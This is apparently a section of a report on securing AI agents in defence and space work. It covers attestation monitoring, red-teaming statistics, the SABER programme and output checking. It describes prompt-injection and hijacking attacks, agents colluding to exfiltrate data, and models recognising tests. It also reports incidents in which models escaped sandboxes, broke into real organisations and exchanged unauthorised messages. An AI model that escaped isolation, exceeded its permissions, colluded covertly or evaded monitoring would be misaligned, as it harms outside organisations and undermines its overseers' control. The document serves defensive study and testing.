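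A gateway can check only the requests that pass through it. Li and colleagues built AEGIS (unrelated to the Mars rover software), which records what an agent does on the computer itself. It adapts attestation, in which one computer sends another signed evidence of its state. Traditionally, this evidence shows which software is running. In AEGIS, it also shows which files the agent opened, which addresses it contacted, which programs it started and how much data it moved.

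In AEGIS, each agent has a profile of permitted behaviour, which a person can write, take from a template or have a language model derive from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to one job, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive version. A monitor on each machine reports to a central verifier, by default once a second. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to files, suspends the job, or ends the job and cancels the agent's credentials. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, because two agents could work together to move data out while each looked harmless.

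Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on one 256-core server: instructions in shared files, instructions left in temporary storage by another user's job, a compromised tool, and several agents working together. AEGIS caught each kind in all three trials. The median detection time was about half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. By then, a median of 50 to 519 bytes had leaked, depending on the attack, which is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but enough to hold a password or an encryption key.

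These trials can't establish a reliable detection rate. Even if the 12 had been a random sample of real attacks, catching all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 22%. AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions, which by the same calculation is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 7%.

In a separate controlled test, AEGIS again caught all four attacks. A data-leak filter, a file audit and a strict sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) each caught two, and a monitor that checked each agent separately caught none. Li and colleagues designed the attacks and set up the other defences, so an independent team might find a smaller advantage. A version of AEGIS that checked only file locations caught none of the attacks. Without its library of known injection patterns, which is off by default, AEGIS caught three.

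The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting. In the worst case, monitoring added 28% to the running time of a program that only read files. Li and colleagues also estimated an overhead of 4% with 500 agents, but this figure comes from the controlled study, not a working cluster.

How well AEGIS works depends on its profiles, which Li and colleagues say people should review where the stakes are high. It also assumes that nobody has compromised the operating system or the job scheduler. An agent could still write a false number into a file it was allowed to edit without breaking any rule.

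### Advice without measurements

Much of the advice on zero trust for agents lacks such figures. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems* (June 2026) summarises a roundtable of US federal officials who spoke on condition that they not be quoted by name. ATARC is a nonprofit that brings together government and industry, and its report is not formal guidance. The report recommends that agencies give AI systems verified identities and the least access they need, put them on separate network segments, monitor their actions, test them with hostile inputs and keep out unvetted tools. It also recommends that people remain accountable for decisions. This advice agrees with the measures above, but the report gives no error rates or example configurations, and it describes the governance of agents as still at an early stage.

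*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambitious architecture for groups of language models that run on devices such as vehicles. It would treat every input and output as potentially malicious and check it by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification. This could work for a spacecraft command with precise limits, but nobody can write a complete specification for a paragraph of intelligence analysis. The paper describes its overall framework as a vision.

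Short-lived tokens and separate networks have long been used in ordinary computer security, so it is reasonable to use them with agents before anyone has measured their effect there. But neither ISACA nor ATARC reports how many harmful actions these measures prevent.

### Testing the isolation itself

Two incidents in 2026 show why an organisation should test its barriers rather than rely on a diagram of them. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data.

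METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's separate account.

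OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the sandboxes shared a service with unknown flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warnings. For example, one team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the extent of the problem, and the tests resumed after repairs.

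OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models did not have to bypass any barrier, because their internet connection was open. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the connection, and the prompt stated that the models had no internet access. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model's malicious code ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

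One model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer one stopped. Three incidents are too few to compare models, but an operator can't rely on a model to respect a boundary that the network doesn't enforce. Both companies were testing models' hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents don't show how often an agent with a routine task, such as ordering brake pads, would break into other systems.

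Sampling transcripts would have been a poor way to find Anthropic's open connection. A reviewer who read 500 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one of the six that revealed it. Trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox takes seconds and could have found the fault before the first run.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It now requires testers to check the sandbox before every evaluation and to tell the model what it may and may not do. For its own tests, Anthropic has also added software that blocks a suspected escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

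Checking for an open connection would not have found the unknown flaws at OpenAI. An organisation can prepare for such flaws by adding a second barrier behind the first. OpenAI says it has built controls to prevent a single compromised service from giving a model access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also investing in simulated attacks that test these boundaries continuously.

A unit could test its brake-pad agent in a similar way. Before a new version goes into use, a tester working from inside the agent's environment tries to open an outside website, read another unit's records, order 25 sets, contact another agent and use an expired token. All five attempts should fail, and each should leave an entry in the log. The tester repeats them whenever someone changes the network or the gateway.

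The agent also needs a permitted way to give up. If brake pads are out of stock, it should be able to report this and stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Anthropic found that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and has since added a test with no permitted solution.

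### What the limits cost

Tighter limits make an agent less useful. When Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, it can do little damage, but it also can't reach the files on the user's computer. Someone has to reconfigure a sandbox for each new capability. Isolation can also hide an agent's activity from its owner's security staff. Companies that used Cowork found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

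Asking a person to approve everything can cause approval fatigue, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard. Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests mounted up. The 93% figure alone isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of requests by 84%. At that rate, a user who used to see 100 a day would see 16 and could spend about six times as long on each.

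Poor connections make some of these controls harder to use in the field. The officials at ATARC's roundtable described missions with little bandwidth or no outside connection, and agencies are investing in models that run on site for them. If the gateway is in a distant data centre and the link fails, the agent must either stop or act unchecked. An agent that orders parts can wait, but one that helps steer a vehicle may not be able to. The vehicle could carry its own gateway and send the log when the connection returns.

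A satellite has the same difficulty on every orbit. If operators can contact it only once every 90 minutes, a 15-minute token would expire long before the next contact. They would have to issue one that lasts at least 90 minutes, which would give a misled agent at least six times as long to misuse it. To compensate, they could allow only a few commands that they had already tested in a simulator. The attestation verifier would also have to run on board, because at one report a second, a verifier on the ground would receive 5,400 reports at each contact, too late to stop anything. Li and colleagues measured overhead on a 256-core server, so engineers would have to measure it again on the satellite's much smaller processor.

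## Testing the system with hostile and misleading inputs

Access limits reduce the damage that a misled model can do, but they don't show how easily someone could mislead it. A unit can find out through adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail before an opponent or an accident does. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement from the Pentagon's research agency, cites NIST's definition of a red team as an authorised group that imitates a possible adversary's attacks. The purpose is to improve security, so testers need to do more than list successful attacks.

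### A test from start to finish

The supply officer's unit found that an instruction hidden in a route document could make its model halve a fuel estimate. A full test of that model would begin by defining the harm to the mission, such as "the officer receives a figure more than 10% too low, with no warning". For a convoy that needs 5,600 litres, this means any figure below 5,040. This definition is better than "the model follows a hidden instruction", because the model might follow one without doing any damage.

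The testers then list everyone who can affect the model or what it reads. Officers type the requests, clerks update the vehicle register, engineers outside the unit write the route documents, and the supplier changes the model. An opponent with a stolen account could act as any of them.

The list should also record how much each of these people knows about the system. The red team in SABER, a DARPA programme that tests battlefield AI, will work with white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). White-box testers can usually examine the inside of a model, grey-box testers know part of the design, and black-box testers can only send inputs and read the results. Hidden-box testers presumably can't even do that and have to guess how the system will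 react.

Next come the test cases. For the fuel model, they could fall into five classes:

| Class | Test case | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | A route document includes text that tells the model to change its estimate | The figure follows the text |
| False source data | The register gives one type of truck an impossibly low fuel consumption | The model uses the value without a warning |
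| Ambiguous order | The request names a convoy that matches two entries | The model picks one without asking or stating its assumption |
| Request for restricted information | An officer asks about the fuel stocks of a unit whose records he may not see | The answer reveals the stocks or enough to work them out |
| Ordinary misuse | A hurried user pastes personnel records into the request | The model copies personal details into the estimate |

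Tests that use false data need a careful definition of failure. If a clerk enters 0.35 litres per kilometre instead of 0.4, the model cannot detect the error from the register alone, and the fault lies with the register. If the entry is 0.004, or another document contradicts it, the model should raise a warning.

The last class needs no opponent and may be the most common. Giang (2025), in *Safeguarding Sensitive Data*, cites a report by the company Harmonic Security, which analysed tens of thousands of prompts to commercial chatbots and found sensitive data in 8.5% of them. She also cites researchers at another company, Tonic.ai, who recovered up to 40% of the sensitive data in sentence-length texts from the texts' embeddings alone. Embeddings are lists of numbers that software uses to search text by meaning. If the fuel model retrieves documents through an index of embeddings, testers should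 attack the index as well as the chat window.

Each hostile case also needs an ordinary version, such as the same route document without the planted text, so that testers don't blame the attack for errors the model makes anyway. If the model gets 4% of the ordinary versions wrong and 10% of the hostile ones, the planted text probably accounts for about six percentage points of the hostile error rate.

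The testers fix the scoring rule before they see any results, because it is tempting to excuse a near miss afterwards. For the fuel model, a program can compare each estimate with the spreadsheet. For an agent, the scorer should use the log of its actions rather than its reply. The testers should count refusals separately, because a model that refused every request would never give a dangerous figure but would be useless for planning a convoy.

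Because the software picks words partly at random, the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. The testers therefore run each case several times, always in a fresh session with dummy data and no connection to real orders. They should check the isolation before they start, given what happened in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests.

Suppose the unit writes 60 hostile cases and runs each five times. It gives 40 of them to the repairers and withholds the other 20. The model fails in 36 of the 200 runs on the shared cases (18%) and 19 of the 100 runs on the withheld ones (19%). The repairers then tell the model to ignore phrases like those in the 40 cases. Failures fall to 2 in 200 (1%) on the shared cases but only to 14 in 100 (14%) on the withheld ones, so the repair works mostly on the wording of the tests the repairers saw.

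A better repair would limit what a planted instruction can affect. The unit could let the model take only the route's length from the document, and have a program reject any length that does not match the map. Once the repairers have studied the failures among the 20 locked cases, those cases are no longer a fair test, so the testers have to write new ones. They also rerun the ordinary twins to see whether the repair has made the model refuse legitimate requests.

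### What the numbers can show

Suppose the repaired model then completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. After *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If they had seen 3 failures in 300 trials, the observed rate would be 1% and the upper limit about 2.6%.

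The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Running 20 cases 15 times each also makes 300 runs, but if the result depends mostly on the case, the testers learn little more than they would from 20 trials. The upper limit could then be as high as 15%. The cases must also resemble the attacks that the unit will face, and no formula can account for a kind of attack that the testers did not think to include.

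An opponent may also try more than once. An attack that works 2% of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. To keep that chance below 5%, the unit would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per try. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Real attempts are rarely independent, as the US AI Safety Institute found when it tested agent hijacking, in which planted instructions take over an agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the institute's January 2025 technical blog, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A new attack, developed with red-teamers from the institute's British counterpart, succeeded 81% of the time on tasks its designers had held back. Someone who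 had run only the old attack would have thought the same agent far safer than it was.

The institute also repeated attacks 25 times, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had been equally vulnerable and every try independent, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. Attacks on some tasks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while attacks on others succeeded within a few tries. A unit should report results for each kind of harm separately, because an average can hide one action that an attacker can trigger almost at will.

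*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger test, a public competition that the UK institute supported. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 of the attacks led an agent to break its rules. Only about 3.3% of attacks succeeded, but at that rate 50 independent tries would have an 82% chance of at least one success. In follow-up tests on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

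Both sets of results come from models that suppliers have since replaced. Anthropic reported a much lower success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that defences have improved. However, the benchmarks differ, so the difference between the rates does not measure the improvement.

### The Pentagon's red-teaming programmes

The Pentagon's best-documented test of language models concerned medicine. In autumn 2024, its chief AI office and its health officials asked more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts to look for faults in three popular models. The participants tested the models at summarising clinical notes and at answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence,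 a technology nonprofit, ran the crowdsourced testing (DefenseScoop, 2025).

Clinicians can notice some faults that a security specialist would miss, such as a summary that leaves out a drug allergy. But calculating a failure rate from the 800 findings requires knowing how many attempts were made. If each of 200 participants had made 20 attempts, 800 faults would be a 20% failure rate. With 200 attempts each, it would be 2%. An awkward phrase also counts the same as a dangerous dose in the total, and several people may have reported the same fault. The exercise is good evidence that the models needed more work before clinical use, but a hospital could not use the total to choose between them.

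SABER is more ambitious, but it does not test generative AI. DARPA limits it to "discriminative" AI, which recognises or classifies things, and excludes large language models. It is still relevant because its designers want to test complete systems in the field, while most research on attacks has taken place in laboratories. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

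*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), which the programme's manager presented to possible contractors in March 2025, describes a plan for two nine-month exercises. A ground vehicle must drive itself across rough terrain and a drone must finish its mission without a human pilot, while a red team tries to slow the vehicle and make the drone fail. The red team may combine physical objects, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and inputs designed to confuse the AI. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, each lasting at least a week.

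Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as follows:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *θ*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *θ*<sub>C</sub>*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of creating the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to 1. The red team aims to raise *R* above its starting value by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

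For example, if an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 8 kilometres an hour, *P* is 0.4. With equal weights and *T* and *C* both at 0.5, *R* is about 2.14. If the team later produces the same attack in half the time, *R* rises 22%, to about 2.61. The team would then have met the target for the third experiment without slowing the vehicle any further. *R* is useful to DARPA, which wants red teams that work quickly and cheaply, but a commander deciding whether to trust the vehicle would need to see *P* by itself.

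The formula also has two problems. For the drone, Bastian lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack, so *P* would rise and the red team's score would fall as the attack worked better. Using the drone's success rate under attack would fix this. He also describes 1/*R* as a stand-in for security risk, although 1/*R* falls as attacks become quicker, cheaper and more damaging. These may only be slips in a briefing, but trying the formula on a made-up result before an exercise would reveal them.

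SABER also omits the repairs and retesting that complete an adversarial test. DARPA says the red team will share feedback with the systems' owners, but that making the systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. Someone else will have to do that work and pay for it. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for SABER in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The work is classified as secret and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the results.

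### An experiment on prompts for defence and space

Giang's doctoral dissertation in systems engineering at Colorado State University deals directly with generative AI in defence and space. She recommends a zero-trust mindset in which human auditing, adversarial prompt testing, anomaly detection and explainability "must become part of the standard operating environment". Her experiments concern a different measure, wording prompts so that a model reveals fewer sensitive details.

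Giang asked Gemini to write requirements for an imaginary satellite that approaches other objects in orbit, then gave them to ChatGPT-4o and asked it to work out the mission. She did this with five prompts. One asked for an ordinary satellite and another for an anti-satellite mission. The other three asked Gemini to rewrite the anti-satellite material discreetly, under explicit restrictions, or with extra context about what to protect. A second experiment used performance targets instead of requirements.

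In one study, without special prompts, an average of 60% of Gemini's statements contained sensitive details, such as jamming techniques, the payload or the ability to strike another satellite. With the prompts, the average fell to under 31%, and the discreet prompt worked best. ChatGPT mistook the discreet performance targets for those of a spacecraft built for precision manoeuvres and scientific observation.

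This shows that Gemini left out many details when a cooperative user asked it to, but not that the prompts would protect a secret. Gemini had invented the details, so there was no real information to leak, and nobody tried to trick it into revealing anything. ChatGPT was given only the finished text, while a foreign analyst might also know who ordered the satellite and where it was going.

The samples were also small. Gemini wrote only 10 requirements for the anti-satellite mission. If 6 of 10 statements contained sensitive details under one prompt and 3 of 10 under another, a gap at least that large would arise about 37% of the time even if the prompts made no difference. Statements in the same answer also influence one another, which further weakens the evidence. Giang noticed that identical prompts produced slightly different answers, which is a good reason to run each prompt many times.

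Discretion may also have made some of the text less useful. In one case, Gemini replaced "survivability" with "durability". Parts that last ten years could meet a durability target without helping the satellite survive an attack. Giang found that the vaguer targets still suited the mission, but a specialist who had not seen the original would be a better judge of that.

Her experiments did not test any of the four practices she recommends. She acknowledges that some of the general descriptions still hinted at sensitive capabilities, and leaves adversarial testing to future research. Her results support the narrower advice of telling a model what to leave out before it drafts something. The hijacking tests give a stronger reason for adversarial testing than the dissertation does.

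A follow-up could test the security claim directly. Researchers could place 20 invented secrets in a set of documents, instruct the model to protect them, and have testers try to extract them through ordinary questions and planted text. Over many runs, they would count how many secrets the model revealed with and without the special prompts.

### Human and automated testers

Running 3,000 trials by hand at five minutes each would take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Software can run them overnight, changing the wording of an attack slightly each time to find what works. People are better at deciding which harms matter and at noticing failures that nobody had defined. In the medical pilot, for example, the participants were useful partly because they knew what a good clinical note looks like.

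Some evidence suggests that automation also finds more successful attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 hacking challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although people working by hand sometimes solved creative problems about five times as fast. Only 5.2% of the participants used automation, and they may have been more skilled than the rest. Assigning people to one method or the other would give a fairer comparison.

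People did better in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences with automated attacks and a human red-teaming contest. The people succeeded where some of the automated searches had failed. The two studies used different targets and software, so they don't show whether people or software are better in general. A sensible division of work is for people to find new kinds of attack and for software to produce hundreds of variations on each.

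SABER may eventually automate part of the first job as well. Bastian wants a software agent that reads information about a system and recommends which attacks to try. A unit using such an agent would still need people to look for attacks it doesn't suggest.

Automated scoring makes mistakes. A scoring model that wrongly marks 2% of safe runs as failures will report about 60 false failures in 3,000 safe runs. Someone should read every reported failure and a sample of the passes, since the scorer may also miss real failures.

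### Why a pass is not proof of safety

Opponents can study a defence and adapt their attacks to it, which a fixed test doesn't do. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero. The original figures may have been correct for the attacks the developers tried. To learn how well a defence will resist opponents who adapt, a unit has to give its testers time to study it and try again.

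Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This doesn't show that the model behaves better in tests, but if it did, the results would make it look safer than it is. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by copying real requests, including their typing errors and irrelevant attachments.

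Classified work makes realistic testing harder. Testers on an open network can't use secret documents, and a model may handle invented ones differently because they lack the usual abbreviations, markings and gaps. The secret version of a system may also have different filters, data sources or tools. Testing on the secret network solves some of these problems, but fewer people can take part. DARPA requires a secret clearance for SABER's exercises and excludes techniques classified above that level, so its red team cannot use everything a foreign intelligence service might.

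A unit could run most of its trials on an open copy of the system and repeat perhaps 50 on the secret one. If the open copy fails 2% of the time and the secret one fails in 6 of 50 trials, or 12%, the open results don't reliably predict how the secret system will perform. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that they do, because 50 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%.

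Failures are easier to interpret than passes. One successful attack proves that the attack is possible, so the unit doesn't need 300 trials before it repairs the fault. In the fuel example, 19 failures in 100 runs would be reason enough to delay the launch. Testing also lets a buyer compare two models on the same cases, and shows whether a repair worked or only shifted the failures to other inputs.

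The cases remain useful after the test. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the Pentagon intends to turn the findings of its medical pilot into reusable test sets. A hospital could run them on each new version of a model and have clinicians look for faults that the sets don't cover.

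## Checking an output against independent evidence

A model that passes its tests can still get the next output wrong, so each output needs an independent check. The options, roughly from strongest to weakest, are fixed rules and limits, simulation, comparison with source documents, recalculation by another method, and a second AI model. The order can change with the task. For example, recalculating a fuel estimate in a spreadsheet is a better check than running most simulators, but no single formula can check a driving route.

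### The Perseverance drives

NASA combined several of these checks on 8 and 10 December 2025, when its Perseverance rover drove routes on Mars that Anthropic's Claude had helped to plan. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so its drivers at JPL cannot steer it in real time. They normally study the terrain, mark a route with waypoints (fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions) and send the whole plan at once.

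According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers also gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language. The self-criticism may have improved the route, but it was not an independent check, because the model was judging its own work.

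Engineers then ran the commands through JPL's digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader test, which checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The difference is important because a valid command can still send the rover into soft sand. The number of variables doesn't measure the quality of the test either, because a simulator would miss a sand ripple that was absent from its terrain map, however many variables it checked.

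Neither organisation reports an error that the simulation caught, and the changes they describe came from people. When the drivers reviewed Claude's route, they also had images from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen. These images showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers split the route more precisely there. Anthropic calls the changes minor. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the drivers also set the start of the 10 December route themselves, using images of the ground ahead. JPL's claim that the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong, at least for the second drive.

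The drivers found the ripples partly because they had better evidence, the ground-level images. Claude might have found the ripples if it had seen those images, and a second model with only the orbital images might also have missed them.

The rover added another layer of checking as it drove. Its navigation software, ENav, builds a map from pairs of camera images and finds paths that are safe for the terrain, according to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026). JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing several paths from moment to moment. The software could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones". It can steer around an obstacle between two waypoints, but it cannot plan very far ahead because it relies on the rover's view.

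| Check | Evidence it used | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | Drive commands and a simulated rover | No report of an error caught |
| Human drivers | Claude's route and ground-level images | Minor changes, including one near sand ripples |
| Keep-in zones | Boundaries around the permitted ground | No report of an attempt to leave them |
| Rover's navigation software | Camera images during the drive | Chose paths between waypoints, with no published count of hazards avoided |

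Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Its record for one Martian day is 411.7 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Both drives succeeded, but two successes are very weak evidence of reliability. If each drive had a 78% chance of failing, two in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time. The drives also tested the waypoints, drivers and navigation software together, so a poor waypoint could have gone unnoticed if the drivers or software corrected for it.

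JPL and Anthropic have not published a comparison of Claude's routes with similar routes that people planned alone. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time, but it is unclear whether this estimate includes checking time. To measure the benefit, JPL could have Claude and human drivers separately plan the same 30 drives. Other drivers would then correct all the routes without knowing who had planned each one, and JPL could compare the planning time, the review time and the number of dangerous mistakes.

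### Fixed rules and limits

The keep-in zones are fixed rules. A program can calculate whether a point lies inside a boundary, and the model's explanation, however convincing, doesn't affect the result. A headquarters could use similar rules to reject a course of action that sends a vehicle beyond its fuel range, and a satellite operator could reject any command that would drain the battery below a set level.

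*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an assistant that answers scientists' questions about routes for a simulated lunar rover based on NASA's VIPER mission. The assistant's language model can run a separate route planner but cannot override it. The rover has 24 hours to visit three drilling sites. When the researchers forced it to visit the sites in a less efficient order, the planner returned a route that takes 24.45 hours. Comparing that time with the 24-hour limit would be enough to reject the route.

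A 23.9-hour plan would pass a check against a 24-hour limit, even if one patch of loose soil could delay the rover by an hour. Engineers therefore need to leave a margin for errors in their data. If a rover can safely climb a 20-degree slope and the map may be wrong by 3 degrees, the limit should be no higher than 17 degrees.

### Runtime assurance

Rules can also take effect while a vehicle is moving. In runtime assurance, when a complex controller proposes an action, a monitor predicts whether a simpler controller that engineers trust could still keep the vehicle within a safe region afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the simpler controller takes over until the danger has passed.

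The monitor has to act early enough for the vehicle to stop before the boundary. A drone flying towards a forbidden area at 10 metres a second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, needs 10²/(2 × 2), or 25 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the drone could travel another 5 metres before the monitor reacts. The backup must therefore take over at least 30 metres from the boundary, and earlier if there is a tailwind or the position reading is uncertain.

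This approach is attractive for AI because engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller always behaves well, only that the monitor, the backup and the switch between them work. Curiosity's software uses the same principle when it halts a drive because the rover has tilted too far, with stopping as the backup.

A well-known example from aviation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. Here the complex controller is usually the human pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system recovered his aircraft from the dive. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with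 saving more than ten pilots.

These rescues are strong evidence that a backup system can protect against one well-defined danger. They don't show that runtime assurance would work equally well with a generative model in control, and the F-16 system does nothing about a wrong target or a shortage of fuel. Runtime assurance also needs a safe action to fall back on. An aircraft can climb and a rover can stop, but software cannot turn a false intelligence summary into a true one, so the nearest equivalent is to withhold it.

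### Where simulators mislead

Simulation can reveal problems that nobody has written a rule for, such as a sequence of individually safe commands that leaves a rover facing the wrong way. But a simulator tests a plan only against the conditions its engineers included. In 2009, NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft sand and never got free. A simulator that modelled the hills and rocks correctly but treated all the ground as firm would have made such a route look safe.

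Kim and Kim (2026), in *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy*, surveyed 24 simulators, image generators and related tools for planetary robots. None explicitly modelled limits on communication or on the robot's onboard computer, though one tool partly covered communication and another partly covered computing. Only three explicitly modelled energy use, and two more partly covered it. The survey excluded internal tools, so it doesn't assess the quality of JPL's digital twin. The tools also had different purposes, and one that makes training images doesn't necessarily need a battery model.

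An omission of this kind can still change the result of a test. Suppose a simulated drive takes 150 minutes on an office computer, and the rover has to finish within 170 minutes to send its data. If the rover's slower processor makes the drive take 20% longer, the rover will need 180 minutes and miss the deadline. Kim and Kim note that Perseverance processes images and plans its path while it drives, so computing time can affect the drive.

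Running a simulation many times doesn't correct a wrong assumption. In the lunar study, the researchers ran one plan 200 times with randomly varied speeds, and the rover finished within 24 hours in 99.5% of the runs. That figure is useful if the real rover's speed varies in the same way. If the soil is softer than the researchers assumed, the real success rate could be much lower, and 10,000 more runs with the same range of speeds would not reveal the error.

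Engineers can look for such errors by running old missions through the simulator and comparing its predictions with the recorded telemetry. They can also give it plans that contain deliberate errors. If it catches 18 of 20 unsafe routes but misses the only two that cross loose sand, those two misses are more informative than the 90% detection rate.

### Checking text claim by claim

For a memo or an intelligence summary, the independent evidence is the documents that should support it rather than a simulator. A checker can compare the text with those documents one claim at a time. For example, the sentence "Twelve trucks failed their brake inspections in March because the depot had run out of pads" makes separate claims about the number, the month and the cause. The inspection record may confirm the first two while no document mentions the depot's stock. The checker should then remove the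 explanation or find evidence for it.

For each claim, the checker finds the relevant passage in the source documents, compares names, dates, units and qualifications, and marks the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". A claim marked "not found" may be true, but the writer still needs a source for it. The checker then reads the source documents for important facts that the draft left out.

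*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates much of this process. The software extracts factual claims from a model's answer, searches for evidence and reads the full sources, including PDFs. It checks separately whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model correctly named a paper about a set of test questions but described the questions as time-sensitive, when they were chosen because their answers should not change. A reviewer who checked only that the paper existed would have missed this mistake.

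To test the software, two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims by hand, which took about 10 hours. In 92.5% of cases, they agreed on whether the source supported the claim. The software agreed with their joint verdict in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for an older tool that reads only short search extracts. These results are promising, but the claims came from only 10 answers to research questions.

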